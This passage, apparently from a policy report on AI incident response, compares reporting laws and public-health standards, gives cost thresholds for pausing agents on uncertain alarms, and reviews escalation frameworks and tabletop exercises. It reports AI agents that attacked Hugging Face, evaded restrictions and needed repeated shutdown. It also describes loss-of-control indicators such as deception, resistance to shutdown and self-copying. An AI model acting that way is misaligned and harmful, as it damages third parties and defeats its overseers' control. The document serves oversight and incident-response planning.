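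Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a broader law, which the governor vetoed. He reportedly regards the narrower version as a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A federal rule looked distant. Eleven AI bills, one of which included incident reporting, cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

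These laws have another weakness that a broader definition would not fix. Every reporting deadline is counted from when the company recognises the incident. OpenAI connected the July attack with its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its role a day later, faster than any of the rules would have required. The nine days between the break-in and that discovery would not have counted towards any deadline. A company can therefore gain time by looking less carefully for incidents.

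### What public health asks for

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, have a similar gap because their notification deadline doesn't cover the time a disease spreads before the government starts to assess it. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. A single case of smallpox or of a new type of human flu requires notification without that judgement.

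The 7-1-7 target allows seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify and seven to respond. By this standard, OpenAI would have missed the detection and response limits in July. It recognised what its agents had done on 20 July, 12 days after the relevant activity began. It told Hugging Face that day and stopped the last copy of the main model nine days later, on 29 July.

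Health authorities often miss the target too. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries*, examined 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Stage | Limit | Events that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
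| Early response | 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| All three | | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The true record is probably worse, because an outbreak that nobody noticed could not enter the study. The countries did best at notification, which is the only stage that AI laws regulate. The researchers also recorded the cause of each delay. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and hospitals, while delays in notification and response arose more often in district and regional offices. A regulator could ask AI companies for the same three dates after every incident, along with the cause of each delay. This would take little effort and show whether money should go to sensors, to triage or to the people who decide.

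### When to act on an uncertain alarm

Suppose an alarm suggests that a company's agents are spreading a harmful instruction. Pausing them for a day would cost $100,000. If the incident is real, the pause would avert $10 million in damage. If *p* is the probability that it is real, pausing saves *p* × $10 million on average, so the company should pause if

*p* > cost of acting / loss that acting would avert = $100,000 / $10,000,000 = 1%

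At exactly that threshold, 99 of every 100 pauses would be false alarms. The 100 pauses would cost $10 million in total, and pausing for the one real incident would save the same amount. Many managers would still think a system with that many false alarms was faulty.

The loss in the formula includes only the damage that acting would prevent, not damage already done. If half the affected agents run on customers' machines and would keep running despite the pause, the pause averts $5 million and the threshold is 2%.

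Reversible steps have a lower threshold because the company can end them as soon as the alarm proves false. If investigators usually need three hours to settle the question, a needless pause costs about $12,500 instead of $100,000, and the threshold falls to about 0.13%. By this standard, a slight suspicion would have been enough to halt the single test that OpenAI's staff let continue in June 2026. Permanent steps, such as deleting a model or cancelling a product, might cost millions and prevent little more harm than a pause would, so a company seldom has reason to take them before the investigation is over.

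If the alternative is to investigate first and pause only if the alarm turns out to be real, an immediate pause prevents only the damage done during the three hours. If a real incident would do $1 million of damage in that time, an immediate pause is worth its $12,500 cost if the alarm has more than a 1.25% chance of being real. If it would do only $100,000 of damage, the threshold is 12.5%. So the choice between pausing first and investigating first depends mainly on how fast the damage grows, not on how large it could eventually become. An agent that can wipe a database in nine seconds would finish before an investigation could lead to a pause.

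A company that can take partial steps can take the cheapest on a faint suspicion and keep the rest for better evidence. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it can roll back a model worldwide or restrict what a model may do, for example by limiting its use of tools. Suppose that cutting off the agents' internet access costs $5,000 and averts $4 million of the $10 million, so the threshold for that step is about 0.13%. Once the company has done it, a full pause costs another $95,000 and averts another $6 million, so the threshold for the pause rises from 1% to 1.6%.

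Companies can also take precautions without an alarm. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, because the model had reached a threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

False alarms push the threshold up. Each one annoys customers and makes staff slower to respond to the next. If that damage is worth $200,000 per false alarm, the company should act only if

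*p* > ($100,000 + $200,000) / ($10,000,000 + $200,000) ≈ 2.9%

If people have become so sceptical that they carry out only half of the pause, the averted loss halves and the threshold is 5.8%. Acting on most alarms would still be justified for a monitor with a positive predictive value of 10%, but not for one with a value of 1%.

Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance in the first hour of an incident, so the rule is mainly useful when the probability is far above or below the threshold. A well-known weakness is that a large enough claimed loss can justify a pause for practically any alarm. If someone claims that an incident could cause a trillion dollars in damage, a chance of one in ten million is enough to justify a $100,000 pause. The company then has to ask how that particular alarm could lead to such a loss, and what it would do about the next hundred alarms for which someone makes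 the same claim.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The United States once acted on a small chance of a huge loss and regretted it. In early 1976 a new flu virus caused severe illness in 13 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. The virus resembled the one scientists believed had caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

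Vaccination began on 1 October. By then the southern hemisphere's winter had passed, and nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. The pandemic never came, but some 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government suspended the campaign on 16 December. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

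Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair*. The scientists who advised on it had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but the memo sent to Washington described it as a strong possibility, without a number. Suppose that vaccination would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, a cautious figure since even a mild pandemic can kill tens of thousands of Americans. Counting deaths alone, 30 deaths from the vaccine would then justify vaccinating if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.3%. A 2% chance in March was well above that threshold, even with some allowance for unforeseen side effects.

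The better criticism is that the plan set no date after March for a mandatory review, which Neustadt and Fineberg saw as one of the main faults. The government had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Making it was reversible, since unused doses only waste money, but an injection can't be undone. The evidence changed greatly in the six months between the two steps.

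David Sencer, who led CDC at the time, still defended the campaign 30 years later. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Stockpiled vaccine might also have come too late for many people. The campaign needed ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population, and a vaccine takes around two weeks to work, while flu can cross a country in less time than that.

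The same test applies to an AI company. Preparing a response and then waiting is sound only if the response works faster than the incident grows. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o took OpenAI about 24 hours, in which an incident that doubles every six hours would grow 16-fold. A company that can cut off its agents in five minutes can safely wait far longer for better evidence than one that needs a day. Companies should also give every emergency measure an expiry time, after which the measure ends unless someone renews it and writes down why. Otherwise, a pause may continue only because nobody wants the blame for lifting it, which will make the next one harder to order.

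### Escalation levels and whether anyone can see them in time

Staff handling an incident in the middle of the night can't work out probabilities from scratch, so several groups have proposed fixed levels or triggers for bringing in more senior people or stronger measures. In a fast incident, a trigger is useful only if somebody can observe it within minutes or hours.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets out five warning levels above normal operation.

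| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is large |

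Levels 2 to 4 depend on the number of incidents across different products and companies. No single company can count them, and the public databases that try to are months behind. At level 5, a warning would do little good. The scale can track how the general danger changes from quarter to quarter, but it would not have helped much in July 2026. Until Hugging Face published its notice, someone who saw only OpenAI's side could have placed the agents at level 1, because they were taking a controlled test. With Hugging Face's evidence, the same behaviour fits much of the description of level 4.

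*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes triggers for international action. Its eight criteria, applied in order, sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". The third is the most useful for speed. It requires immediate escalation, even if no harm has occurred, when a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone copies a model's weights out of the company, or when the developer loses control of it. This criterion is based on the short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report. Developers can often observe these events directly, whereas the resulting harm happens on other people's machines or in other countries.

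Other criteria would be met too late in a fast incident. One requires harm to have reached the fourth of five severity levels, which means waiting for victims to report it. The first criterion, whether AI helped to cause the incident, is often the last thing anyone establishes, as in the attacks of autumn 2026. Treating that criterion as provisionally met whenever AI is a plausible cause would be quicker.

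Gomez and colleagues tested the scheme on ten documented incidents, asking which criterion each would have triggered and on what evidence. Five ended as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The scheme worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and worse for harm that builds up from many small cases. Each of Grok's sexualised images scored only moderately, so the scheme could escalate the incident only by grouping them. Even then, the incident did not reach the fourth severity level in any single category on the quantified scale, and the result seems to have depended on the researchers' judgement. They also designed the scheme themselves, so an independent team might find more faults.

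For harm that never stops, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change in its rate. Banks do this with fraud, which they tolerate up to a set level. A company could apply the same trigger to hourly data to detect a change quickly. The paper also cites EU rules for financial firms, which use measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. A sample can show within hours that an incident has probably passed the client threshold, but the disruption threshold can't be passed until a day has gone by.

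*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases the response on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. Accidental cases have other causes, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, like the halts that stop trading when a market crashes. For adversarial cases, the recommended measures are authorised by people and escalated step by step, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. The framework does not cover detection, and it concentrates on catastrophes, so its upper levels go far beyond anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

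It makes sense to distinguish adversaries from accidents, because only an adversary adapts to each measure responders take, but responders can rarely tell which they face in the first hour. Anthropic first described its models' attacks on real systems as closer to operational failures, and withdrew that judgement about two months later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in ways nobody had planned, which looks accidental, but they also evaded restrictions, which looks adversarial.

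The first measures are much the same for accidents and adversarial incidents. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of measures includes kill switches and sandboxes for accidents, and closer monitoring and targeted isolation for adversaries. A company can therefore trip the circuit breaker based on the agents' behavior and work out the cause later. The cause matters more when the company wants to switch the agents back on. After an accident, it can restart them once it has broken whatever linked them together. After an adversarial incident, the system may have left copies of itself elsewhere, so an early restart could set off the incident again.

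### What exercises have found

Few published exercises have tested these arrangements. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident, to test whether policymakers understood loss of control as well as AI companies and researchers did. The exercises confirmed a gap in knowledge about the possible consequences of such an incident. An official who has to learn what an AI agent is before making a decision will add hours to the delay.

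The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024. The exercises informed its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which explains what companies can voluntarily share with the government and how. The playbook should help with notification, but it does not specify who may order a pause.

Experts seem to want more of this work. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Incident response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important projects. Systems for sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

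A tabletop exercise usually gives participants the facts in order and plenty of time to discuss them, so it can reveal confusion about roles but is a poor test of how quickly people would respond. Unannounced drills with deliberately introduced incidents are a harder test, and a company could extend them to include the regulator. The organisers would also record when the regulator's duty officer answered the phone. They should also run the drill with a false alarm, to see how long the company takes to switch everything back on.
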